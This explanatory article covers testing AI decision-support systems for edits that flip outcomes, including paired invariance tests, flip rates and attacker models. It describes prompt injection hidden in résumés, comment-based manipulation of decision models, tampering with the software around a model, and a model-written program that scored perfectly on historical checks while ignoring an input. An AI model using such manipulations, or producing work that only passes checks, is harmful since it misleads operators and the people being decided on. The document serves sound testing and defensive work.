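# Testing decision-support AI: changing inputs to move the outcome, and checking consistency on unusual cases

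## What decision-support systems are and the two faults testers look for

Decision-support systems are software that gives a score, ranking or recommendation on a case, for a person or another program to act on. Lenders use them on loan applications, employers on job applications, public agencies on benefit claims and hospitals on patients waiting for care. Testers check the accuracy of these systems, but they also look for two faults that accuracy can miss. The first is that someone may be able to move the outcome by changing an input that should not matter. The second is that cases that deserve the same treatment may get different decisions.

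Most such systems follow the same steps. A case arrives as form fields, documents, images or a mix of these. A model turns it into a *score*, often the probability of some event such as on-time repayment. The operator chooses a *threshold* that turns the score into a decision or recommendation, for example to approve at 0.60 or above and refuse below that. Some operators also set a band of uncertain scores in which the system makes no decision and passes the case to a person, which is called *abstention*. A person or another program then acts on the result.

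A medical example shows how the threshold affects a system's errors. *Parity-Skeleton First-Passage Dynamics and Optimal Intervention in Two-Sided Discrete Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a rule that scores monitored patients by the probability that, within 30 days, their condition will reach a level that calls for escalation. The rule flags anyone who scores 0.20 or higher. In a simulation of 8,000 patients, about 19% reached that level. The rule caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest, so roughly four in ten flags were false alarms. A clinic short of nurses could raise the threshold without changing the model, but it would then miss more of the patients who needed attention.

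In lending, one organization may produce the score and another make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to meet their payments and passes the result to banks. The bank formally makes the decision, but in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) the Court of Justice of the European Union observed that too low a score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court therefore treated the score itself as an automated decision where the bank draws strongly on it.

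New York City's rules on hiring software address the same problem. An employer may have a tool that scores résumés and a recruiter who reads the scores. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rules cover the tool if the employer relies on its output alone, weights it above every other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including a human's. The tool can therefore be covered even if a recruiter signs off on each decision. *Triage Score* (2026) points out that human decision-makers in medicine and criminal justice frequently rely on recommendations from decision-support systems, so a tester should not assume that the recruiter will correct a bad score.

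### Three kinds of system

In traditional credit scoring, a model trained on past loans takes in a row of values, such as income, debts and months of credit history, and returns a score. An applicant can influence the score only through those values, and the same values normally produce the same score.

General language models, the kind behind chat assistants, can take in whole documents, such as a résumé, a doctor's letter or a bundle of payslips. They produce text, which other software must parse. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) explains that a developer who wants a probability for each possible answer has to reconstruct it from the probabilities of the word fragments the model generates. The wording, layout and order of the documents are all part of the input, so the input can change a great deal while the facts of the case stay the same.

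Typed decision models are language models that return only a probability, a chosen option or a score, and no free text. The company TypeSafe AI introduced the type with Jev in September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes these models from conventional classifiers, whose categories are fixed in training, and from chat models, which can answer with anything. The caller of a typed decision model supplies the options with each request, and the model spreads its probability over exactly those options. In the 28 early papers that Tang and Zheng reviewed, the typed format had not shown an accuracy advantage of its own. Jev's clearest gains were in speed and cost.

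Jev takes a *state*, which describes the case, and one or more questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three question types, shown here with invented questions about a loan file.

| Question type | Example | What the model returns | Usual way to get a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noul | Does the applicant have a regular income? | A probability of yes, from 0 to 1 | Yes if above 0.5 |
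| Choice | Approve, refuse or send to a loan officer? | One option, a probability for each option, and a confidence figure | Take the chosen option |
| Score | How well do the documents support the stated income, from 0 to 4? | A value on the scale, a probability for each level, and a confidence figure | Take the nearest level |

Two of these numbers are easy to misread. The value from a Score question is an average over the levels, as Brom and Weigang note, and may not be the level the model rates most probable. If the model splits its probability evenly between the two extremes, 0 and 4, the value is 2 and the software records a middling case. Jev's confidence figure rescales the top probability. With *k* options and a top probability *p*, it equals (*kp* − 1)/(*k* − 1), so a top probability of 0.80 becomes a confidence of 0.60 with two options and 0.70 with three. An operator who writes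 "0.80" into a rule needs to know whether the rule refers to the top probability or the confidence figure.

The format also gives a human reviewer little basis for judging the output. In *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026), Jev receives a patient record and a question about a clinical condition, and returns a label, probabilities and a confidence figure without any explanation.

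In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) put 10,938 questions to 25 model configurations. Jev answered 78.4% correctly, compared with about 80% for the best general language models. It did well when the evidence was in the input but fell behind in medicine, finance and law. That weakness matters for a decision-support product because wrong decisions in those fields can have serious consequences. They also found that decision models often picked the most likely outcome correctly but substantially overstated its probability, which makes any threshold based on that probability unreliable.

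Several vendors now offer typed decisions. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) lists models with the same interface from Together AI, Cloudflare, Perplexity and others. OpenAI made a similar service generally available in October 2026 (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026), by TypeSafe's founder Diogo Almeida, gives a price of $0.042 per million input tokens (word fragments), with no charge for output. At that price, running a thousand variants of a thousand-token loan file would cost about four cents, which testers and anyone else with access to the system can afford.

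### Manipulable outcomes and inconsistent decisions

Almeida also claims that Jev is more consistent than existing language models and "returns similar answers for similar inputs". Both faults violate roughly this property, but in different ways.

Suppose a lender approves loan applications that score 0.60 or higher. Dana enters her occupation as "self-employed carpenter", scores 0.58 and is refused. She applies again with "carpenter, self-employed", scores 0.62 and gets the loan. Her work, income and debts have not changed. This is a *manipulable outcome*, one that an applicant, or a broker who has noticed the pattern, can change by editing the application in a way that gives no legitimate reason for a different decision.

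Milan has the same finances as Dana. He writes "self-employed carpenter", is refused and goes home. He and Dana deserved the same answer and got different ones, which is an *inconsistent decision*. Nobody cheated Milan, and he will probably never find out that Dana got a different answer.

Rosa's finances match theirs too, but her previous bank sent its records late, so the field for months of credit history is empty. The system treats the blank as zero and scores her at 0.49. Her refusal is also an inconsistency, but she could not have exploited it, because she has no control over that field and may not know that it exists.

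The faults overlap because every successful manipulation produces a pair of inputs that deserved the same decision and did not get it. But decisions can also be inconsistent without manipulation, as Rosa's case shows. This difference affects both the remedy and the test. If the lender blocks repeat applications, Dana can no longer get the loan that way, but Milan and Rosa are not helped. A tester checking for manipulation searches for a change that produces the desired outcome, as a motivated applicant would, while measuring how often decisions are inconsistent requires a fair sample of the differences that occur in ordinary use, including those that no applicant chose.

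Some inconsistencies come from how the operator sets up a request. According to TypeSafe AI's documentation, each question is evaluated in isolation, even when a request contains several. Delaunay tested this property on seven openly available models with the same kind of interface, not including Jev, and found that asking several questions together changed some models' answers. If a hospital used such a model for triage, adding a second question to the request could change some patients' priority even though their records stayed the same.

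### Why average accuracy reveals neither fault

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a system decides correctly. Testers usually measure it by submitting each case once, so they don't learn how the system would have decided the same case in another form.

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 applications and the system gets 100 wrong. The tester then rewords all of them without changing the facts, and the system gets a different 100 wrong. Accuracy is 90% both times, but 200 applicants received opposite decisions under the two wordings. Tang and Zheng describe a milder case in their review, a study of contract documents in which equal overall scores hid different individual decisions.

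Errors on rare cases barely change average accuracy because there are so few of these cases. If ten applications in 1,000 have Rosa's blank field and the system gets every one wrong, accuracy drops by at most one percentage point.

A high probability on the individual decision is not much help either. Calibration, the property that Jev's makers advertise, means that answers given with a probability of 0.9 turn out right nine times in ten. Brom and Weigang stress that this describes groups of decisions, not individual ones. In their tests, a single typo could change even a decision given with a probability of 0.9999. They also used English text to set a threshold for accepting Jev's decisions automatically, which was meant to keep those decisions at least 95% accurate. It did so in only 8 of 51 other language settings, a problem that an English-only accuracy figure would not have revealed.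 The task was sorting short everyday requests by intent, which is very different from credit or medical decisions, so the figures may not carry over.

Another difficulty is that the right answer is often unknown. A lender does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so accuracy measured on past loans covers mostly the people it approved. Testers can compare a system's decisions on two versions of the same application without any repayment record.

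For reasons like these, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide for security testers, separates validating performance on a set of intended inputs from simulating attacks. Simulating attacks covers manipulation, but it would not necessarily uncover a case like Rosa's, because she is not attacking anything.

### Flips and how to count them

A *flip* is a change of decision between the original input and a changed or repeated one. Dana's rewording produced a flip. If it had instead raised her score from 0.40 to 0.58, the score would have changed much more, but the decision would have stayed the same.

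The *flip rate* is the share of tested cases whose decision flips. For *n* cases, with *d*(*x*) the decision on the original input and *d*(*x*′) the decision on the changed one:

flip rate = (number of cases where *d*(*x*′) ≠ *d*(*x*)) / *n*

Delaunay uses this measure and adds a second, half the sum of the absolute changes in the option probabilities, to detect changes that don't cross the threshold. For a yes/no question with a threshold of 0.60, a fall in the probability of yes from 0.95 to 0.62 gives 0.33 on the second measure but no flip, while a fall from 0.61 to 0.59 gives 0.02 and a flip.

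Some systems change their answer even when the input stays the same. The *baseline flip rate* is the flip rate when the tester submits the same input again. Tang and Zheng cite one study in which 4 of 510 Jev labels (about 0.8%) changed on an identical repeat, and another in which at most 1.33% of decisions on 300 questions changed. With a baseline this low, a 20% flip rate after rewording would be evidence that the rewording had an effect, but a 1% rate hardly would be.

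The *query budget* is the number of inputs a tester or attacker may submit to the system for one case. A case normally counts as flipped if any permitted attempt succeeds, so a larger budget can raise the flip rate. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of flipping a decision, 100 attempts would flip it with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts on one case are not independent (an application far above the threshold may not flip in any of the 100), so the true figure would usually be lower, but the budget can still be the main influence on the result. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) allows 100 queries per case. In a study that Tang and Zheng review, text that left the right answer unchanged flipped between 2.2% and 61.4% of Jev's initially correct decisions, depending on how hard the researchers searched for text that worked. A flip rate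 therefore means little without a description of the change and the number of attempts allowed. The reader also needs to know whether *n* counts all cases or, as in that study, only those that the system first got right.

Wang and colleagues point out that a changed decision shows influence, but that the new decision may be correct if the change brought in new facts. A flip alone therefore doesn't prove a particular error. When both inputs deserve the same decision, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, and if the original was right, the tester can conclude that the new one is wrong without evaluating it separately.

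### Where the tests come from

Software engineers had to test programs without knowing the right answers long before decision models existed. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described programs whose correct output nobody can practically establish, and in 1998 T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between outputs instead. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same result for *x* and π − *x*, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct value. Searching for the most damaging change owes more to research on adversarial examples. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. Social scientists had also been running paired comparisons on human decision-makers. In an audit study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan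 answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 fictitious résumés and varied the names at random. Résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Wang and colleagues connect their tests to the decision-theory principle of *invariance*, which requires equivalent descriptions of a problem to lead to the same choice. Psychologists have long documented people violating it. In each of these traditions, someone must first establish that the two inputs are equivalent, which a theorem does for sines but a person has to judge for a loan file.

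## Deciding which input changes should leave the decision alone, and who could make them

A changed decision doesn't prove an error by itself, so before a test, testers have to determine which edits should not affect the decision.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, deal with this problem by measuring two things. They wrote up 102 invented candidates in five ways each, with the same skills and experience but different length, layout and polish, and recorded which of two candidates each screening system ranked higher. Llama-3.1-8B, the language model that was best at recognizing the stronger candidate, changed 29.6% of its rankings when the presentation changed. Since a change can also correct a mistake, they treat this rate as a measure of instability and report it beside *validity*, the share of pairs in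 which the stronger candidate gets the higher score. Llama's validity was 78.1%. A keyword-matching method changed only 4% of its rankings, but its validity was 48.8%, about as good as tossing a coin. (Its stability came partly from the design of the test, because the rewrites kept many of the phrases it matches.)

### Three kinds of paired test

In a paired test, the tester submits an original input and an edited copy, then compares the two outputs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought this idea from metamorphic testing to language software with a method called CheckList.

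An *invariance test* makes an edit that should not change the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines, which should not affect whether a tweet counts as friendly or hostile. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of these tests. Reordering the words in Dana's occupation on a loan application is the same kind of test.

In a *directional test*, the tester knows which way the score should move but not how far. Ribeiro and colleagues added sentences such as "You are lame." to tweets and recorded a failure if the rating became more positive by more than 0.1. Google's service failed 34.6% of these tests. A lender's tester might add an unpaid debt and check that the score doesn't rise.

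An *answer-changing test* uses an edit that makes a different decision correct, so the tester has to know what the new decision should be. CheckList includes such edits among its directional tests. For example, two questions about the population of England stop being duplicates if one of them now asks about Turkey. (CheckList's own third category, the minimum functionality test, consists of simple examples with known answers and involves no pairs.)

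Liu, Sun and Wang (2026), in *WenSight-Decision-1 for Direct Decisions under E-commerce Rules*, apply paired tests to a model that makes decisions for online shops. In one of their examples, a customer service system proposes a $60 refund against a refundable balance of $80. The rules allow the refund if checks on ownership, permission, currency and disputes all pass. Rewording the case should leave the answer at "allow". If the permission status becomes unknown, the right answer is to ask for more information, and if permission is definitely missing, to deny the refund.

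Their model changed its decision in 7 of 719 reworded pairs (0.97%). When they varied the order of the options, their identifiers and the spacing, it did so in 1 of 365. Both rates are far lower than those Chen and Xiao found, but the tasks are very different. The shop model receives explicit rules, and its makers trained it on these tasks with the options in random order. The pairs also came from development cases, not from the final test. There, accuracy was 96% on cases from the same source as much of the training data and 77% on cases written separately, so the model could well change its decision more often on unfamiliar cases.

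A set of paired tests needs all three kinds, because each of them misses faults that another would reveal.

| Faulty system | Invariance test | Directional test | Answer-changing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | Passes | Passes, if the score only has to avoid the wrong direction | Fails |
| Applies the rules but also reacts to wording | Fails | Usually passes | Usually passes |
| Gives higher scores to applicants with more debt | Passes | Fails | Passes, unless an edit changes the debt |

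In practice, some systems ignore part of their input. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, written by a language model, that simulates how loan applications move through an office. In the historical records, every applicant took exactly one day to complete a form. The program read each applicant's actual time but always used one day instead. It reproduced the whole history, and the platform that generated it gave it a perfect score. But when it simulated an applicant who finished the form in one second, its result was a day late.

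To find such faults, their checking tool changes the same kind of input on another case and requires the output to change. It also requires everything before the change to stay the same, and it never accepts an answer just because it passed a test in which nothing should change. In their experiments, programs written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers. Checking the programs against history missed 207 of these, while the targeted tests missed 5. The targeted tests also lost some correct answers, 123 out of 2,052 on the platform where most of the errors occurred.

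Someone testing a loan or hiring system should pair every invariance test with a second edit to the same field, one that ought to change the score. If rewording "self-employed carpenter" leaves the score unchanged, the tester should also change the occupation to "unemployed". If the score still doesn't move, the system may not be using the field at all, so its stability under rewording doesn't show that it handles rewording correctly.

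### Where the expected result comes from

Refund rules state what should happen in most cases. Hiring rarely has rules that explicit. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, get around this by splitting everything a résumé contains into attributes that are relevant to the particular job and attributes that are not. Writing *R*(*a*) for the set of candidate *a*'s relevant attributes, they require two things of any valid screener:

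- If *R*(*a*) contains everything in *R*(*b*) and something more, the screener should prefer *a*.
- If *R*(*a*) = *R*(*b*), the screener should treat the two as equally qualified, whatever their names, gender or hobbies.

To create the test pairs, a language model starts from a real job advertisement and writes a résumé that meets exactly the required qualifications. Removing some of these gives a weaker candidate, and adding some of the advertisement's preferred qualifications gives a stronger one. An equal pair consists of the résumé and a reworded copy, each with different signals of race and gender added. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger candidate in 96% of unequal pairs. The right response to an equal pair was to abstain, which the tested models did not do reliably.

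These rules give no expected result for many real comparisons. For example, one applicant might know bookkeeping but not payroll software, while another knows payroll software but not bookkeeping. Neither has all the other's skills, so any answer could be defensible, and a tester should leave such pairs out.

Deciding which attributes are relevant takes judgment. Spelling mistakes, for example, are irrelevant in a welder's application but highly relevant in a proofreader's. The operator should therefore agree to the list of irrelevant attributes before the test. Otherwise, it can dismiss any unfavorable result by claiming that the attribute was relevant.

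Even with an agreed list, an edit may change more than the tester intended. Chen and Xiao used an automatic check that accepted a rewritten résumé only if it kept all the required facts and added no job-relevant skills. It accepted 505 of 510, but a check like this could still pass a rewrite that turned "helped run the office" into "ran the office". Castleman and colleagues read 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors, such as a skill that had changed only in the résumé's summary. Wang and colleagues had a separate language model list every new claim in an added comment, without telling it which decision was correct. On 30 comments with known answers, it rejected all 20 that broke the rules but also 3 of the 10 that were fine. For an invariance test, wrongly rejecting an edit is better than wrongly accepting one, because a rejection only loses a test case, whereas an edit that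 adds a fact can make a correct response look like a fault.

### When a changed decision counts as wrong

Wang and colleagues consider a change of decision legitimate if and only if it can be attributed to an authorized change of facts. They call any other change a manipulation. An authorized change comes from a source that the operator allows to supply or correct facts, such as a bank that sends payment records or a designated reviewer.

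The definition also supplies the reasoning for counting any flip of a correct decision as wrong:

1. The question put to the system fixes a rule *R*, for example "approve if monthly income is at least three times the repayment".
2. The record and any authorized updates supply the facts *F*. The correct decision follows from the two, so *D*\* = *R*(*F*).
3. An outsider adds text without any new fact, meaning that it makes no claim about the case beyond what the record already states or strictly entails. *R* and *F* are the same as before, and so is *D*\*.
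4. If the system's original decision was *D*\*, any different decision is wrong.

The last step requires a case that was originally decided correctly, so the tester needs to know the right answers for the original inputs. An ordinary invariance test, such as rewording Dana's occupation, does not require those answers, but if the decision changes, the tester cannot tell from the test which of the two decisions was wrong.

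The definition gives an odd result when an outsider is right. Consider a benefits system that overlooks a medical certificate on page six of a claim and refuses the claim. A charity worker, who may comment on the claim but has no authority over the record, points out the certificate. The system then approves the claim. The comment added no fact, and the new decision is correct. Under the definition, this is still a manipulation, because no authorized source changed anything.

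Wang and colleagues accept this consequence. They judge a change by where it came from, not by whether the comment was true, and suggest that an operator who wants such comments to count should send them through an authorized reviewer. That rule is sensible for running a system, because a system that needs this protection can't reliably tell honest corrections from clever persuasion. In a test report, though, the rule would be misleading, because the charity worker's comment would appear as a successful attack. Counting only cases that the system first decided correctly avoids this problem, since those cases have no wrong decision for a comment to correct.

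An outsider may also supply new, true information. For example, a former employer might write that an applicant's contract ended last month. This adds a fact, so step 3 fails, and a changed decision would not show whether the system made an error. Such an edit does not belong in an invariance test. The operator should decide separately whether former employers count as an authorized source and who verifies what they write.

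A harder objection concerns step 1, because some questions barely define a rule. If the question is "Is this applicant a good fit for the team?", a comment that argues for one reading of "good fit" may change the decision without changing any fact. Wang and colleagues count this as manipulation but acknowledge that some readers will see it as editing the question. The operator can reduce this dispute by specifying thresholds and what each option means. If the question must stay vague, the tester should report these flips separately.

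### Gaming and real improvement

People who want a favorable decision can also change the facts themselves. Research on how they respond to a decision rule is called *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this to select pupils, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

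They model the situation as a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule *f* that gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. An applicant with attributes *x* can then change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2 to the applicant, so the applicant makes the lowest-cost change that secures acceptance if it costs less than 2, and otherwise does nothing. The decision-maker succeeds if the final decision is right for the applicant's original attributes.

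In this model, the decision-maker can compensate by raising the threshold. If the school wants homes with 100 books, and parents would pay for up to 50 more, it can require 150. Only families that start with at least 100 will reach 150, so the school admits the pupils it wants. But a family with 120 books now has to buy 30 more that it may never read.

Another common response is to keep the rule secret, which Hardt and colleagues consider unreliable because details leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. So testers should not assume applicants know nothing about a system just because its operator has published nothing.

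Their model treats every change as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, object that decision-makers want some changes to happen. A teacher hopes that a test will make students study, and an employer is glad if applicants prepare for an interview by learning material they will need in the job. The difficulty is that the evaluator sees only *features*, such as test scores, and not the effort behind them. In their model, feature *i* has the value

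*F*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(Σⱼ *α*ⱼᵢ*x*ⱼ)

where *x*ⱼ is the effort a person puts into activity *j*, *α*ⱼᵢ is how much that activity contributes to the feature, and *f*ᵢ is an increasing function with diminishing returns.

The grading rule can determine whether a student with one hour gains more by studying or by cheating, even if we ignore the diminishing returns. Suppose studying adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework, while cheating adds 3 to the test only and copying answers adds 3 to the homework only. If each counts for half the grade, studying raises the grade by 2 points, and cheating or copying raises it by 1.5. If only the test counts, studying still adds 2 but cheating adds 3. Similarly, a system whose decision depends on one easily altered field is easy to game. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an evaluator can encourage the desired effort exactly when people cannot improve their features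 by shifting that effort into something undesired. If any reasonable rule achieves this, a weighted sum does too.

The same edit can reflect a real improvement or an attempt to game the model. Two applicants add a bookkeeping certificate to their résumés, though only one took the course. Their files are identical, so no test of the model could or should separate them. Adding a required certificate is an answer-changing edit, and the model should respond to it. Whether a false certificate gets someone hired depends on the whole process, including whoever checks certificates. The tester has to write down whether the test concerns the model or the whole process, or a model that correctly responds to qualifications will look manipulable.

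Real improvement sometimes differs from gaming in how long its effects last. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model by Harris and colleagues in which real improvements carry over to later decisions but effort spent on gaming does not. For instance, money borrowed for a week to improve a bank balance is gone by the next review.

In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the threshold choose manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail, over improvement, which is certain to work but takes much more effort. The result is theoretical, but it gives testers a reason to include many cases just below the threshold, where small edits are also most likely to flip the decision.

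Some real changes are undesirable. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child welfare system that uses a family's reliance on public services to estimate risk. Families may avoid food stamps or public housing to keep their score down. Such a system could pass every paired test, because the fault is in the behavior it rewards.

### Who can change what

An edit belongs in the test if someone could plausibly make it or if it happens by accident. In its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (AI 100-2), the US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by what they can do and what they know. The most relevant capabilities here are editing the inputs of a system in use and *query access*, the ability to submit inputs and see the predictions. Other capabilities, such as tampering with training data, need different kinds of test.

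A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about it and uses the same interface as everyone else. A *gray-box* attacker falls in between, for example knowing the design but not the training data. NIST recommends no single setting, since white-box tests show the worst case and black-box tests are the most practical. Most people who deal with a decision-support system know much less about it than its developers do, but their access varies widely.

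**The subject of the decision**, such as an applicant, usually sees only the outcome and perhaps a short explanation. Applicants control their own wording and documents, and rewording takes minutes. They may get only one or two attempts at the real system, but they can practice cheaply on a similar public model.

Some job applicants already try to manipulate AI résumé screening. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found text hidden from human readers in about 1% of résumés, with a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. Over 90% of these insertions contained no explicit instruction to the model, so a tester who tries only explicit instructions would miss most of them.

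In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested self-promotional text that added no qualifications. The text reliably improved an applicant's rank when candidates were similarly qualified and few used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did. When candidates differed in quality, it helped less on average, though it occasionally lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one. A tester who edits one résumé in a pool of unedited ones is therefore measuring the manipulator's best case. With a fixed passing score instead of a ranking, one applicant's gain need not cancel another's, so everyone who adds such text could pass.

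**Third parties** include referees, people who file complaints and customers who comment on a support ticket. They normally control only their own text and may never learn the score. Wang and colleagues assume a more capable outsider, who can add up to ten comments of 400 characters each, sees the probabilities after every query and knows the correct decision. That is a reasonable worst case if the outsider can buy access to the same model, but it overstates what a referee could do with one letter and no feedback.

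**Staff who enter data** often see both the score and the threshold. They can correct a field and resubmit within seconds, sometimes without anyone noticing. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied almost 250,000 retail loan applications at a lender whose ratings used only hard information, such as income and debts. Loan officers whose pay depended on loan volume still manipulated the ratings significantly.

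Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found a similar pattern in the scores that decided who could receive social benefits in Colombia. A sharp break in the distribution of scores appeared exactly at the eligibility threshold when local officials received the scoring formula. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. In both cases, the people with the motive and the access were insiders. Operators can look for such a break in their own past scores before running any tests.

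Intermediaries, such as loan brokers and recruitment agencies, may submit each case only once but see the results of hundreds. A broker can learn from those results which job titles tend to get approved, without any one client having to apply repeatedly. The number of queries allowed per case therefore understates how much a broker knows. A realistic test gives the tester a batch of past inputs and outcomes, then allows one attempt on each new case.

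**The software between the model and the application** can change a decision without anyone altering the original documents. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, studied three programs around Jev that can do this. One extracts the case description from a source document, another writes the question, and a third interprets the answer. Their attacker controls the output of one of these programs and knows the policy, the interface and the decision rule, but cannot alter the source document or Jev itself.

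- At the *case description*, they moved an extracted expiry date forward by at most five days, with up to five tries per case. All six people whom the system should have refused got approval.
- At the *question*, they asked whether to withhold permission, while the application continued to treat "yes" as permission. This produced 11 wrong approvals in 12 cases. In the twelfth, Jev answered the altered question incorrectly, so they did not count it.
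- At the *output*, they reused a genuine answer from before a record changed. All 12 people got approval although they were no longer eligible.

Jev correctly answered the question it received in every counted case, so a test of the model alone would have found nothing wrong. The invariance test has to cover the whole path from the source document to the final decision.

Which check worked depended on where the attacker made the change. Checking that the altered question still expressed the policy let all 11 wrong approvals through, but checking that "yes" meant approval stopped them. Comparing extracted facts with the source stopped all six altered dates but also rejected 3 of 36 correct descriptions. These were small, constructed studies that assumed the attacker had already taken over a program, so they show how such failures work, not how common they are. The same faults can arise without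 an attacker, for example when a developer accidentally phrases a question in the negative.

File conversion is a more ordinary example. In Chen and Xiao's results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, simulated conversion errors changed 47.2% of rankings, while padding the text with redundant phrases changed 25.2%. Neither kind of edit changed the candidate's qualifications. The model was not clearly better than keyword matching at finding strong candidates, so conversion errors may not have the larger effect elsewhere.

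The table below applies these distinctions to an invented tool for hiring office administrators. The tool converts each résumé to text, adds a referee's letter and the recruiter's notes, and asks a model for the probability that the applicant meets the advertised requirements. Applicants with a probability of 0.70 or above get an interview. The costs and numbers of attempts are assumptions, which a real tester would replace after talking to the operator and getting permission for any test on the live product.

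| Who | What they see | What they can edit | Cost of an edit | Attempts per application | Test and expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The advertisement; interview or rejection | Résumé wording, layout and claims | Minutes to reword; months to earn a certificate; risk of dismissal for inventing one | 1, plus unlimited rehearsal on a public model | Reword the duties: same decision. Remove a required certificate from a borderline pass: rejection |
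| Referee | The advertisement and the request for a letter | Their own letter | Minutes, and some risk to their reputation | 1 | Add praise that contains no new fact: same decision |
| Recruiter | The whole file, the score and the threshold | Notes and form fields | Seconds; risk of discipline if the system logs edits | About 20 before anyone notices | Enter the same notes in shorthand and in full: same decision |
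| Recruitment agency | The results of about 200 candidates a year | Résumé template and wording | A few hours, spread over all its candidates | 1, informed by earlier results | Move a résumé into the agency's template: same decision |
| Supplier of the connecting software | Documents, questions, probabilities and decisions | Extracted text, the question and how the application reads the answer | One software update, which affects every applicant | Unlimited | Upload the same résumé as a PDF and a Word file: same decision. Correct a required qualification: the decision must use the new version |

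## Changing fields and images to move a score

Once testers know which fields an applicant could edit, and which edits should leave the decision alone, they look for edits that turn a refusal into an approval. A form with 20 fields allows too many combinations to try them all, so testers have to search. They usually look for the easiest edit that works, because an approval that takes an applicant five minutes of editing is a more serious finding than one that requires a forged bank statement.

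### The search problem

Suppose a lender approves a loan if the predicted risk of default, *r*(*x*), is below a threshold *τ*. For a refused applicant with record *x*, the tester looks for a changed record *x*′ that solves this problem:

minimize *c*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *r*(*x*′) < *τ* and *x*′ ∈ *P*(*x*)

Here *c* is the cost of the change to the person who makes it, and *P*(*x*) is the set of records that are possible for this applicant. The tester looks for the lowest-cost change that moves the score across the threshold and keeps the record possible. In a simpler version, the tester limits the cost and checks whether any possible record within that limit gets a different decision. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) gives this version for CaFA, an automated attack on tables of data.

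Research on images usually limits how different the altered image may look. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that cost is a better limit for tabular data. It is hard to say whether switching a payment device from Android to iPhone is a small change, but a fraudster knows what the switch costs. Like Hardt and colleagues in their model of strategic applicants, they also compare the cost of a change with what the attacker gains from it.

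What counts as possible takes more work to define. In a table, it depends on four things:

- Some fields are fixed. A borrower cannot edit a date of birth or a past default. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, use past loans from the US platform Lending Club and fix the 19 fields that the platform controls.
- Each field has a type and a range. Nobody has 2.5 children, and a loan has exactly one purpose code.
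- Fields must agree with each other. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, require that open accounts never exceed total accounts and that the monthly payment follows from the amount, interest rate and term. A $12,000 loan at 12% over 36 months costs $398.57 a month, so an edit that lowers the amount to $10,000 must also lower the payment to $332.14.
- Someone verifies certain fields. An applicant can still change a verified income by earning more or by forging a payslip, but either costs far more than typing a different number.

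CaFA infers many of the relationships between fields from past data. This saves effort, but a pattern that holds in every past record may only reflect which people have applied so far. Someone who knows the forms should review the inferred relationships, or the search will exclude real but unusual applicants.

### A loan refused at 25% risk

In this invented example, a lender approves loans with a predicted default risk below 0.20. Its model adds up the effects of the application's fields on the *log-odds* of default, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the risk. A risk of 0.20 corresponds to log-odds of −1.386. Omar applies for a loan for a new kitchen. His log-odds are −1.10, a risk of 0.25, so the lender refuses him.

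| Change to the application | Log-odds | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.10 | 0.25 | Refuse |
| $200 less in monthly expenses | −1.30 | 0.21 | Refuse |
| Purpose "home improvement" instead of "major purchase" | −1.25 | 0.22 | Refuse |
| Both | −1.45 | 0.19 | Approve |

A kitchen fits either purpose code, so switching codes should not change the model's score. A lower expenses figure should change it, but nobody checks that figure.

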